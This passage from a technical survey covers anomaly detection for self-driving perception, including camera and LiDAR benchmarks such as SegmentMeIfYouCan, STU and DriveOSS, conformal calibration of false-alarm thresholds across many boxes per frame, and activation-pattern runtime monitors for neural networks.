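Most methods train on Cityscapes, and an anomaly is an object outside its 19 classes. The three dominant benchmarks differ in where their anomalies come from and where in the scene they can appear.

| Test set | Images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | Small obstacles that the researchers placed on the road |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 for validation | Obstacles in a selection of Lost and Found images |
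| Fishyscapes Static | 30 for validation | Objects from PASCAL VOC photographs, pasted into Cityscapes scenes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AnomalyTrack | 100 for testing | Mostly larger objects anywhere in the scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, ObstacleTrack | 327 for testing | Small obstacles on the road, some at night or in bad weather |

The mattress in the lane would fit either SegmentMeIfYouCan track. A bear beside the road would count only in AnomalyTrack.

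In these benchmarks, the anomaly is the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID pixels that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. It appears in the tables below as "false alarms at 95% recall" and is not comparable with the FPR95 of the box benchmarks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table lists high scores from each year. OoDDINO turns pixel scores into boxes, which it passes to a large segmentation model. UEM compares how likely a feature is under learned distributions of familiar and unfamiliar objects.

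| Test set | Method | Average precision | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObstacleTrack | OoDDINO, 2025 | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| ObstacleTrack | SAFe, September 2026 | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| AnomalyTrack | UEM, 2025 | 95.6% | 4.7% |
| AnomalyTrack | LARAD, July 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | PixOOD, 2026 version | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | SAFe, September 2026 | 99.6% | 0.004% |

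The SegmentMeIfYouCan results have almost stopped improving. UNO, a mask method from 2024, already had an average precision of 96.3% on AnomalyTrack, with fewer false alarms than LARAD. A method can also score high without masks. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) works only on individual pixels, and Delić and colleagues list its average precision on AnomalyTrack as 94.2%.

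No method performs best on every benchmark. PixOOD does very well on small obstacles but scores only 68.9% on AnomalyTrack, where it flags 54.3% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. LARAD leads on AnomalyTrack but scores only 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) improved Mask2Anomaly's score on the same images from 46.0% to 69.5%, still well below PixOOD's score.

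Reported results for the same method can vary widely. Mu and colleagues list the 2026 version of PixOOD at 93.6% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, while Delić and colleagues, who cite the 2024 version, report 40.6%. A developer should rerun all candidates on the same images before choosing one.

LARAD also addresses a hazard that most anomaly methods overlook. A traffic cone or rubbish bin is common beside the road, so its texture is familiar, but it is dangerous in the lane. Many methods learn from objects pasted in from unrelated photo collections, which can teach a network to look for foreign textures. Mu and colleagues instead moved objects from the roadside of Cityscapes scenes onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, leaving more than 6,000 training images in which only the object's position is wrong.

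A method with a high pixel score can still fail to find whole objects. The OoDIS benchmark adds labels for individual objects to some of these test sets. On the OoDIS road-obstacle images, SAFe's average precision for objects is 41.7%, although its pixel score on ObstacleTrack is 95.5%. The object score rises to 66.7% if a predicted object needs an intersection over union of only 0.5 with the true one. Small obstacles contribute far fewer pixels than large ones, so a method can miss several of them and lose little in its pixel score.

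### Running PixOOD in real time

In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues made PixOOD fast enough for a vehicle. The original ran its last steps on the CPU, one class at a time, and copied data between the CPU and GPU for every frame. They moved these steps to the GPU. The score depends on only two numbers per class, so they precomputed it on a 200 by 200 grid and looked up the score for each patch. They also used a smaller version of DINOv2 and compiled the network for the hardware.

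| Processor | Image width | Original scoring | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop (RTX 4060) | 640 pixels | 9.1 frames per second | 181.6 |
| Desktop (RTX 4060) | 896 pixels | 4.9 | 80.4 |
| Embedded (Jetson AGX Orin) | 640 pixels | 4.2 | 75.1 |
| Embedded (Jetson AGX Orin) | 896 pixels | 2.2 | 35.5 |

All the accelerated versions in the table exceed the target of 25 frames per second. The times leave out loading and preparing the image.

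On Lost and Found, PixOOD with the smaller network had an average precision of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8% at 95% recall. These figures come from images 2,048 pixels wide, while the highest frame rates come from images 640 pixels wide. The difference matters for small obstacles because the average anomalous region in Lost and Found covers only 0.11% of the image. At full size, that is the area of a square about 48 pixels wide, or more than three patches. In an image 640 pixels wide, the square is 15 pixels wide, or about one patch.

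Tests on railway images with artificial obstacles confirm that resolution matters, but how much depends on the network. With DINOv2, average precision fell from 46.8% at a width of 896 pixels to 39.5% at 640. With the newer DINOv3, which uses larger patches, precision fell from 56.8% at 1,792 pixels to 10.6% at 640.

False alarms outside the road are a more serious problem. The usual protocol for Lost and Found counts only pixels on the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues counted the whole frame, average precision fell from 87.5% to 0.20%, and catching 95% of the obstacle pixels meant flagging 70.5% of all other pixels. The additional false alarms came from buildings, vegetation and sky. A vehicle can use the resulting map of flagged pixels only after locating the road, and any error in that step can hide an obstacle.

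### What a range measurement adds

A camera monitor has to infer from appearance that the mattress is not part of the road. A LiDAR sensor measures the position of each point, so software can calculate that some points lie 20 centimetres above the surface. This height doesn't depend on the mattress's class, colour or printed pattern. A painted shape on the road may look like an obstacle in a camera image, but it has no height.

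One simple approach, which needs no object classes, fits a surface to the road, removes the points close to it and groups the remaining points into objects. But Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, point out that ground removal depends heavily on its settings and misses many smaller objects. If the software removes everything within 15 centimetres of the estimated surface, to allow for bumps and measurement noise, it removes all of a plank 10 centimetres high and leaves only the top 5 centimetres of the mattress.

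The mattress is even harder to detect from far away because fewer laser beams hit it. Suppose neighbouring beams are 0.35 degrees apart vertically. At 10 metres the gap between them is about 6 centimetres, so three beams hit the front edge of the mattress. At 50 metres the gap is 31 centimetres, and all the beams may miss that edge. Li and colleagues add that real scans are incomplete and vary in density, so the same object can produce very different sets of points. This makes it harder to learn a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar shapes.

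### STU: a few dozen points among 100,000

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded the STU dataset with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras around the vehicle. It has 70 sequences with anomalies, 19 for validation and 51 for testing, and two sequences without anomalies. In 68 of the 70, they placed objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards on quiet roads, with spotters watching for traffic. In the other two sequences with anomalies, they came across the objects during ordinary driving.

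They define an anomaly as an object that does not occur in the training data and may endanger the vehicle and its passengers, especially one on the driving surface. The evaluation ignores parking meters and utility boxes because networks have seen them in training without learning a class for them, which makes them neither familiar nor anomalous. Definitions differ between tests. In their work on class imbalance, Li and colleagues also used the SemanticKITTI dataset and counted its "other-object" and "other-structure" classes as OoD.

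Anomalies in STU are typically less than a metre high and average fewer than 50 laser points in a scan of around 100,000. The evaluation covers only objects within 50 metres that have at least five points, so it leaves out the most difficult cases, such as a distant mattress that returns three points.

Nekrasov and colleagues applied several scores from camera research to a LiDAR mask network, Mask4Former-3D. The table gives their results on the test set.

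| Score | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three networks | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.17% |
| Extra class for unlabelled objects | 86.0% | 78.6% | 3.92% |
| Highest logit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0.95% |
| RbA | 66.4% | 100% | 0.81% |
| Repeated runs with random dropout | 61.5% | 82.4% | 0.11% |

RbA, one of the better methods for camera images, is of little use here. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points, it also flags all the normal ones. The network often assigns unfamiliar objects to a known class with high confidence. In one scan, it labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle".

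Later methods do much better. In April 2026, for example, Li and colleagues reached 61.3% on the test set. In November, *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reported 35.7% on the validation set, but the two figures come from different sequences and can't be ranked. ReinSeg starts from LIDO, a LiDAR method that compares each point's features with those of the known classes. For each occupied patch of ground, it looks up relevant information in the eight camera images and adjusts the LiDAR features by at most 10% of their length. Without this limit, average precision fell to 18.4%.

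| Version | Average precision | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LiDAR network adapted to STU | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| With additional layers but no images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| Complete ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |

The cameras account for only 2.7 of the 8.1 points by which ReinSeg improves on LIDO. Average precision was still 35.0% when Zhang, Wang and Zuo supplied images from a different part of the same drive, which weakens their claim that images of the current scene are decisive. Camera failure does little harm, since ReinSeg stayed at least 6 points ahead of LIDO with all views blacked out. ReinSeg runs at 21.8 frames per second.

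ReinSeg's false-alarm rate of 10.6% is too high for practical use because normal points far outnumber anomalous ones. The validation set has 1,960 scans and 194 million points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. At the threshold that gives this rate, ReinSeg catches about 42 anomalous points in an average scan and flags about 10,500 normal ones, most of them on the road surface. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* has a similar false-alarm rate, 11.6%, but an average precision of only 10.7%. Average precision depends mainly on which points rank highest, so ReinSeg's advantage on this measure means that the points it ranks as most anomalous are more often real obstacles.

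### DriveOSS: night, rain and snow

STU contains only clear daytime scenes. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a dataset that adds cloud, rain, snow and darkness. Its 52 scenes provide 12,661 labelled scans, recorded with a 128-beam LiDAR, six cameras and a positioning system. Nineteen scenes have no anomalies and are used for training and for checking the known classes. The other 33, recorded on different routes, contain anomalies such as cardboard boxes, ladders, backpacks and shopping carts.

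An object outside the 19 known classes counts as an anomaly if it lies on the drivable surface or immediately beside it. The evaluation ignores permanent objects further away, such as benches and bus shelters. Unlike STU, DriveOSS keeps the labels of the known classes in scenes with anomalies, so testers can measure whether a monitor wrongly rejects cars and pedestrians.

Yan and colleagues tested 26 combinations of network and score. P3Former, LCPS and Mask4Former-3D are segmentation networks for LiDAR scans. Selected results show how strongly a score depends on the network.

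| Network and score | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.7% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| P3Former with RbA | 89.8% | 45.9% | 3.5% |
| P3Former with maximum softmax probability | 26.4% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA | 67.9% | 100% | 12.6% |
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA, cameras added | 45.4% | 100% | 5.8% |

With P3Former, changing the scoring method raises AUROC from far below chance to nearly 90%. Mask4Former-3D with RbA has the highest average precision, but it must flag every point to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. It evidently ranks some anomalies near the top and others at the very bottom. A developer who compared only average precision would choose this combination and miss its failure at high recall.

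Cameras helped the networks recognise known classes in scenes without anomalies, but did not reliably help them detect anomalies. Adding cameras to Mask4Former-3D lowered AUROC for all five scores tested, while adding them to LCPS raised it for some scores and lowered it for others. ReinSeg addresses the risk that images will worsen anomaly detection by limiting how far they may change the LiDAR features.

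Yan and colleagues also set a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous points on the validation scenes and applied it to the test scenes. LIDO's intersection over union for the known classes dropped from 41.0% to 23.0%, because the monitor rejected many points from those classes. Its intersection over union for the anomalies was 1.07%. If the threshold still caught most of the anomalous points, only about one in a hundred flagged points was a real anomaly.

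Speed is less of a problem. The networks took between 51 and 180 milliseconds per scan on a fast desktop processor, and computing a score from their outputs added at most 0.25 milliseconds. However, the overall figures are weak evidence of performance in snow or darkness, because about 77% of the anomalous points in the test set come from clear scenes.

### Predicting which space is occupied

Laser points cover only the surfaces that the beams reach. An occupancy network divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether each one is free or occupied, and by what class. OoD occupancy prediction adds an anomaly score to each voxel. A voxel can then be marked as occupied without being assigned to a known class, which is what a planner needs to know about the mattress.

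A mattress measuring 2 by 1.4 by 0.2 metres would fill about 70 voxels that are each 20 centimetres wide. The network needs no box, and it can also predict parts of an object that are hidden from the sensor. OccOoD (2025) works this way with several cameras and no LiDAR, and ProOOD (2026) followed with an approach based on prototypes.

The grid also has drawbacks. Voxels 40 centimetres wide would be twice as high as the mattress, so the network might merge it with the road. Zhang, Wang and Zuo note that only point-level scores correspond directly to a measured laser return. The network may predict a voxel's occupancy without a measurement of that voxel, particularly if the input comes only from cameras.

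### Detecting what is in the way instead of what it is

A planner often needs to know only whether something is in the vehicle's path. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, therefore replace the usual classes with two, "harmful" and "harmless". They define a danger zone in front of the vehicle that is as wide as the lane and turns with the steering angle. Its length in metres is

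length = 2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance.

At 50 km/h, this gives about 28 metres plus the minimum distance. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The mattress in the lane is harmful, as is a car in the same place, while the parked cars at the side are harmless.

Taha and colleagues used data from CARLA, a driving simulator, to train a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data with the vehicle's speed and steering angle. The detector was not given the zone and learned it from labelled examples. The test scenes contained 11 kinds of object absent from training, including a barrel, a mailbox and a cardboard box.

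| Objects | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen in training | 74.0% | 88.0% |
| New kinds, ignoring boxes that match no object | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| New kinds, counting those boxes as errors | 65.2% | 34.5% |

Measured by average precision, the detector does almost as well on new kinds of harmful objects as on those it trained on, at least when boxes on empty background don't count. Its most frequent mistake was calling an object harmful one or two frames too early, which is a fairly safe error.

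The labels don't require the detector to identify the mattress, but the detector still has to place a box on it, and a simulator offers far less variety than a real street. Once the detector has boxed an object, the vehicle can compute without any learning whether the box overlaps the planned path. The proposal is therefore useful more for training a detector to box objects regardless of class than for the "harmful" label.

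The definition of harm is also too simple, as Taha and colleagues acknowledge when they call it an initial step. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the zone grows only in proportion to speed. At 100 km/h the zone is about 56 metres long plus the minimum distance, but a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² needs 77 metres to stop. The rule also ignores an object's class. It treats the pedestrian at the kerb as harmless until she steps into the lane, although a planner could slow the vehicle earlier if she were identified as a pedestrian. It also gives an empty carton in the lane the same label as a concrete block.

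## Setting the threshold when a frame holds many objects

The box benchmarks set the alarm threshold at the value that accepts 95% of the ID test items. A vehicle needs a threshold chosen in advance that limits false alarms on new boxes. Conformal methods provide one by ranking each new score among the scores of ID items. In this section, as with the box scores, a low score means a box is unfamiliar.

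### From a score to a p-value

The developer sets aside n ID boxes that played no part in training the detector or building the score. These boxes are the calibration set. For a new box with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1).

Suppose n is 100 and two calibration boxes score as low as the mattress. The mattress's p-value is then 3/101, or about 3%. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level α, such as 5%.

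The bound on false alarms assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the scores is the same in any order. If the new box is ID and its score is exchangeable with the n calibration scores, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Without ties, p is this position divided by n + 1, so an alarm requires a position of at most (n + 1)α. The chance of a false alarm is therefore l/(n + 1), where l is the largest whole number that does not exceed (n + 1)α, and this chance is at most α. Ties only raise p and so make alarms rarer.

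With 100 calibration boxes and a level of 5%, (n + 1)α is 5.05, so a new box raises an alarm if its score is among the five lowest of the 101, and the false-alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. Some monitors leave out the 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value and divide the number of calibration scores at or below s by n. At the 5% level, they raise an alarm when at most five calibration scores are at or below s, which covers the six lowest positions. The false-alarm rate is then 6/101, or 5.94%, which exceeds the 5% bound. This formula can also give a p-value of zero, although an ID box scores below all 100 calibration boxes with probability 1/101.

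*Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) introduced the version of this method that suits large networks. An earlier version recomputed the scores of the whole training set for every new item. The inductive version splits the data once, builds the score on one part and calibrates on the other. Hashemi and colleagues applied it to their whole-frame monitor, using 100 calibration images and the formula without the +1 terms. At a 5% threshold, their monitor raised 3 or 6 false alarms on 100 new images, depending on the layer it used. That is too few images to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5/101 from one of 6/101.

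The argument does not depend on how the network works or how its scores are distributed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) attributes the guarantee to the calibration procedure rather than the anomaly detector. Even a monitor that scored every box at random would meet the 5% bound.

The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines the false-alarm rate for a single set, which is all most developers have. For independent boxes and continuous scores, the true rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. With 100 calibration boxes and a 5% level, its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, and about one calibration set in eleven gives a true rate above 8%. With 1,600 boxes, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

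Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that the bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration boxes, one adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. This makes the guarantee stronger, but the monitor flags fewer unknown objects.

### Why one threshold is uneven

An ordinary car can score low because it is far away or partly cut off by the edge of the image. If the monitor ranks all boxes together, such cars cause most of the false alarms, even when the overall false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

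Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation for equal numbers of small and large boxes. The distance from the trained classes averages 10 for small ID boxes and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects of each size average 2 more. A single threshold of 11.28 accepts 95% of all ID boxes, but it rejects 10% of the small ones and almost none of the large ones. It misses nearly every large unknown object, because their average distance is 2. Ranking each box among boxes of its own size gives both sizes a false-alarm rate of 5% and raises AUROC from 71% to 92%.

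PLUM, their distance score, uses eight such groups: four size ranges, each split by whether the box touches the image border. The argument for the 5% bound then applies within each group. The table lists the groups for a Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. Size is the square root of the box's area in the network's input image, and the last column is 1/(n + 1), the smallest p-value possible with n reference boxes in the group.

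| Size in pixels | Touches border | Reference boxes | False alarms at 5% | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 112 | No | 44,333 | 5.1% | 0.002% |
| Under 112 | Yes | 1,065 | 4.1% | 0.09% |
| 112 to 224 | No | 3,414 | 4.4% | 0.03% |
| 112 to 224 | Yes | 561 | 4.3% | 0.18% |
| 224 to 448 | No | 1,136 | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| 224 to 448 | Yes | 430 | 2.6% | 0.23% |
| 448 or more | No | 68 | 4.7% | 1.45% |
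| 448 or more | Yes | 97 | 5.8% | 1.02% |

The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% across groups with one ranking for all boxes, and from 2.6% to 5.8% with PLUM's groups. Both properties matter, because grouping by size alone still left one group at 36.2%.

Grouping can lower the benchmark result. With Deformable DETR on BDD100K, it reduced the average AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of the ID boxes touched the image border, compared with about a third of the OoD boxes, so a single ranking scored higher by treating border contact as a sign of an unknown object. That difference comes from the benchmark's photo collections. On a road, passing cars also touch the border, so the lower figure probably better reflects how well the detector would work there.

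### Twenty boxes in one frame

A 5% false-alarm rate per box is high when a frame contains many boxes. If a frame has twenty ID boxes with independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the expected number of false alarms is one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the frame's significance level by the number of boxes. With a limit of 5% per frame and twenty boxes, each box gets a level of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This holds even if the p-values depend on one another, provided that each is valid on its own.

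The correction needs much more calibration data. With n calibration boxes in a group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at 0.25% requires at least 399 boxes. PLUM's two groups of the largest boxes have 68 and 97, so the monitor could never flag a box in either group at that level. Large boxes often belong to the nearest objects, so the monitor would stop flagging the mattress as the vehicle approached it.

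More images would solve this. The reference boxes came from a quarter of a random sample of 10,000 training images. If the developer used all 69,853 BDD100K training images and split them the same way, the smallest group would have about 475 boxes. Merging groups would also provide enough boxes, but would bring back some of the unevenness. The adjustment by Bates and colleagues that makes the bound hold for 90% of calibration sets would raise the minimum from 399 boxes to about 1,840.

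Even a 5% limit per frame is loose for a vehicle, because at ten frames per second it allows 1,800 frames with false alarms every hour. Limiting these to one frame per hour would require testing each of twenty boxes at a level of 1 in 720,000, with about 720,000 calibration boxes in every group. A stricter level also makes the monitor miss more unknown objects.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

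A developer can limit the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among all alarms) instead of the chance of any false alarm. Bates and colleagues use the example of a bank whose staff review suspicious transactions and can tolerate some false alarms if most reviews are worthwhile.

The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values in a frame from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k boxes with the smallest p-values. With twenty boxes and α = 5%, the limits kα/m are 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and so on. Suppose a lorry has lost three items, whose boxes have p-values of 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.6%, while every other box is above 5%. Bonferroni flags nothing because every p-value is above 0.25%, but Benjamini-Hochberg flags all three items because the third p-value is below 0.75%.

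This procedure does not help detect a single mattress with a p-value of 0.3%, because its limit is still 0.25%. In a frame without unknown objects, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any alarm and the same 5% limit applies. Most frames in ordinary traffic probably contain at most one unknown object, so false-discovery control has little advantage over Bonferroni within single frames. It is more useful for searching a day's recordings, where unusual boxes accumulate and a person checks the flagged ones.

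All new boxes share one calibration set, which makes their p-values dependent. If the calibration boxes happen to score unusually high, every new box gets a lower p-value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this dependence the main challenge in controlling false discoveries. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate, because the shared set pushes all the p-values in the same direction. The proof requires the ID boxes to be independent of one another and of the calibration data.

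Other ways of combining p-values are less robust. Fisher's test adds the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a group of boxes contains anything unfamiliar. Bates and colleagues showed that its false alarm rate rises from a nominal 5% to 20.5% when there are three times as many new boxes as calibration boxes and both numbers are large. With 399 calibration boxes and twenty boxes per frame, a monitor that pooled p-values across frames would reach that ratio after sixty frames, or six seconds at ten frames per second. For a single frame, their formula gives a rate of about 5.4%.

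### Boxes and frames that depend on one another

Street scenes violate the independence assumption in the proof. Two cars parked in the same shadow resemble each other more than they resemble cars from other recordings. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) gives a weaker condition under which Benjamini-Hochberg still works. The scores of all the ID boxes in the frame must be exchangeable with the calibration scores, given the scores of the unknown objects. The two parked cars violate this condition too, because swapping one of them with a calibration car would break up the similar pair and change the joint distribution.

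Dependence between the scores in a frame changes how false alarms are distributed. If the scores always rose and fell together, only 5% of frames would contain a false alarm at the uncorrected level, instead of the 64% expected under independence. But in each of those frames the monitor would reject all twenty boxes. Real scenes lie between these extremes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that PLUM treats the boxes in an image as independent, and leave multiple testing within an image to future work.

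Lee and Ren (2025), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, study data that come in groups, such as patients from several hospitals. Boxes in frames are grouped in the same way. To compute a single p-value, they draw one calibration item at random from each group, which here means one box from each frame. The p-value is valid if whole frames are exchangeable, the boxes within each frame are exchangeable, and the number of boxes in a frame is unrelated to their scores. The last condition is doubtful in traffic, because busy streets contain more half-hidden cars.

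If these conditions hold, Bonferroni works with 399 calibration frames instead of 399 calibration boxes. Benjamini-Hochberg may still fail, and Lee and Ren give an example in which its false discovery rate substantially exceeds the chosen level. They replace p-values with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when the item is ID, so a large e-value is evidence of an unknown object. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg flags k boxes if each has an e-value of at least m/(αk), and it controls the false discovery rate even when boxes are grouped into frames. With twenty boxes and α = 0.05, flagging only a mattress would require it to have an e-value of at least 400. An e-value cannot exceed K + 1 with K calibration frames, so this also requires at least 399 frames.

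Calibrating on whole frames avoids much of the difficulty. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) distinguishes guarantees for objects from guarantees for images, and notes that an object-level guarantee assumes the objects within an image are independent. A developer can apply this distinction to false alarms by recording the lowest PLUM value in each of n additional ID frames and ranking a new frame's lowest value among them. At a 5% level, at most 5% of ID frames then raise an alarm, however strongly the boxes within a frame depend on one another. This requires at least 19 calibration frames, although the true rate would be very uncertain with so few. The false alarms would fall mostly on crowded streets, because the lowest of fifty values tends to be lower than the lowest of five. For a per-frame limit, this still seems a better starting point than correcting for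 twenty separate tests.

Successive frames remain a problem for every version. A vehicle that waits behind a bus for thirty seconds at ten frames per second records 300 views of the same bus. If the bus has an unusual paint scheme and scores low, the monitor may raise 300 false alarms in a row. The average false alarm rate over many journeys could still be 5%, but the passengers on this journey would experience all 300 alarms. Calibration data have the same problem, because a thousand consecutive frames contain far less information than a thousand frames from different journeys.

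Some results suggest that dependence over time may do only limited harm. *A Conformalized Empirical Bayes Method for Multiple Testing with Side Information* (2025) reports simulations with serially correlated data in which Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within its target error rate, although no proof covered the case, while three other procedures exceeded theirs in some settings. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues proved that split conformal methods, which use a separate calibration set as here, still work for many kinds of dependent data if a penalty is added to loosen the guarantee. Traffic video is much more complicated than simulated series, so a developer should measure the false-alarm rate on complete journeys.

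### When the calibration data no longer match

Calibration scores are specific to the camera, season and detector version that produced them. If the developer retrains the detector, its features change and the old scores become useless. A new camera can have a similar effect. Hashemi and colleagues calibrated their monitor on Cityscapes and tested it on 100 images from KITTI, another dataset recorded in a German city. All 100 images had a p-value of zero, and the researchers counted them as OoD. But an operator who fitted a different camera to the same vehicle might see an alarm on every frame of an ordinary street.

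PLUM's own reference boxes are not ideal either, because they come from images on which the detector trained. A detector may produce more typical features on those images than on new ones, which would make new ID boxes look unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues therefore derived a bound that does not need exchangeability:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + δ.

To find δ, the developer compares the share of new ID boxes below each score, up to the alarm threshold, with the share of reference boxes below the same score. δ is the largest amount by which the first share exceeds the second. For levels up to 10% on BDD100K, δ reached 49.1 percentage points with a single ranking and 5.2 with PLUM. At a 5% level, the bound for PLUM's worst group is therefore 10.2%, although the measured rate was at most 5.8%. A developer can repeat the comparison on new recordings after a change of season or hardware if someone confirms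 which boxes in them are ID.

### Missed objects have no bound

A p-value measures how unusual a box would be if it were ID. A high p-value is no evidence that the box is ID, because an unknown object can resemble a trained class. The monitor with random scores meets the 5% bound on false alarms but misses 95% of the unknown objects that the detector puts boxes around. A bound on misses would require assumptions about the unknown objects.

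An ignored object doesn't even get a p-value. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that the choice of what to calibrate decides whether a conformal guarantee covers objects the detector never finds. The sequential method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* calibrates the detector's confidence threshold, so missing boxes do count. For each calibration image, one of its loss functions measures the share of labelled objects by which the list of boxes falls short. The method lowers the confidence threshold until

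(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 images and a level of 10%, the losses may total at most 9.1. The calculation covers only the classes that annotators have labelled. This loss also counts boxes without checking where they lie, so a box on a shadow can offset a missed pedestrian.

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.10 could still help with the mattress. The candidate box labelled "car", with a confidence of 0.14, would stay in the list, and the monitor could score it. The list would also contain more boxes on empty road, since the method does not limit false detections. If the lower threshold doubled the boxes from twenty to forty, the Bonferroni correction would halve the level for each box to 0.125% and require at least 799 calibration boxes per group.

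## Building a monitor from recorded activations

Conformal methods calibrate a threshold for an existing score. Researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to prove what hardware and software can do, instead build an OoD monitor from the network's activations. They run the training data through the trained network, record the activations in one or more layers, and store a simple set that contains them all. In the vehicle, the monitor raises an alarm when an input's activations fall outside this set. The researchers call the set an abstraction because it replaces the exact values with a description that is easy to store and search.

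An alarm then means that no training example produced activations in this region, though the network's output may still be correct. The alarm's usefulness depends on how closely the set fits the data. The monitor flags ordinary parked cars if the set is very tight and misses the mattress if it is very loose.

### On/off patterns

Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is "on" if its value is positive and "off" otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each image into a string of 40 bits. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor for classifiers from these strings:

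1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the patterns that appear in a layer close to the output.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.
4. In operation, look up the new pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

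With three neurons and γ = 1, the pattern 001 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each recorded pattern adds 820 others.

The monitor stores these patterns in a binary decision diagram because a plain list would soon become very long. The diagram is a graph in which each node checks one bit and leads to one of two further nodes, and patterns that end in the same way can share nodes. A lookup needs at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. In practice, the diagrams become unmanageable beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class output. In the last hidden layer, that influence is the size of the weight connecting the neuron to the output.

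The monitor was tested on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, it covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Test images | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
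| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more likely to point to a real error, but the monitor also misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The monitor flagged about 69% of those errors at γ = 0 and only 16% at γ = 2. All the test images belonged to trained classes, so the table measures how well the monitor finds ordinary mistakes, not unknown objects.

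Later versions avoid the decision diagram. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, one team stored the patterns as plain arrays on a GPU, which compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel. Another extension uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values. The Hamming distance then no longer reliably reflects how far apart two values are, because moving from range 01 to the adjacent range 10 changes two bits.

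One bit per neuron doesn't record how strongly the neuron responds. A neuron that takes values between 1 and 3 for real cars and 20 for the mattress is on in both cases.

### Minimum–maximum boxes

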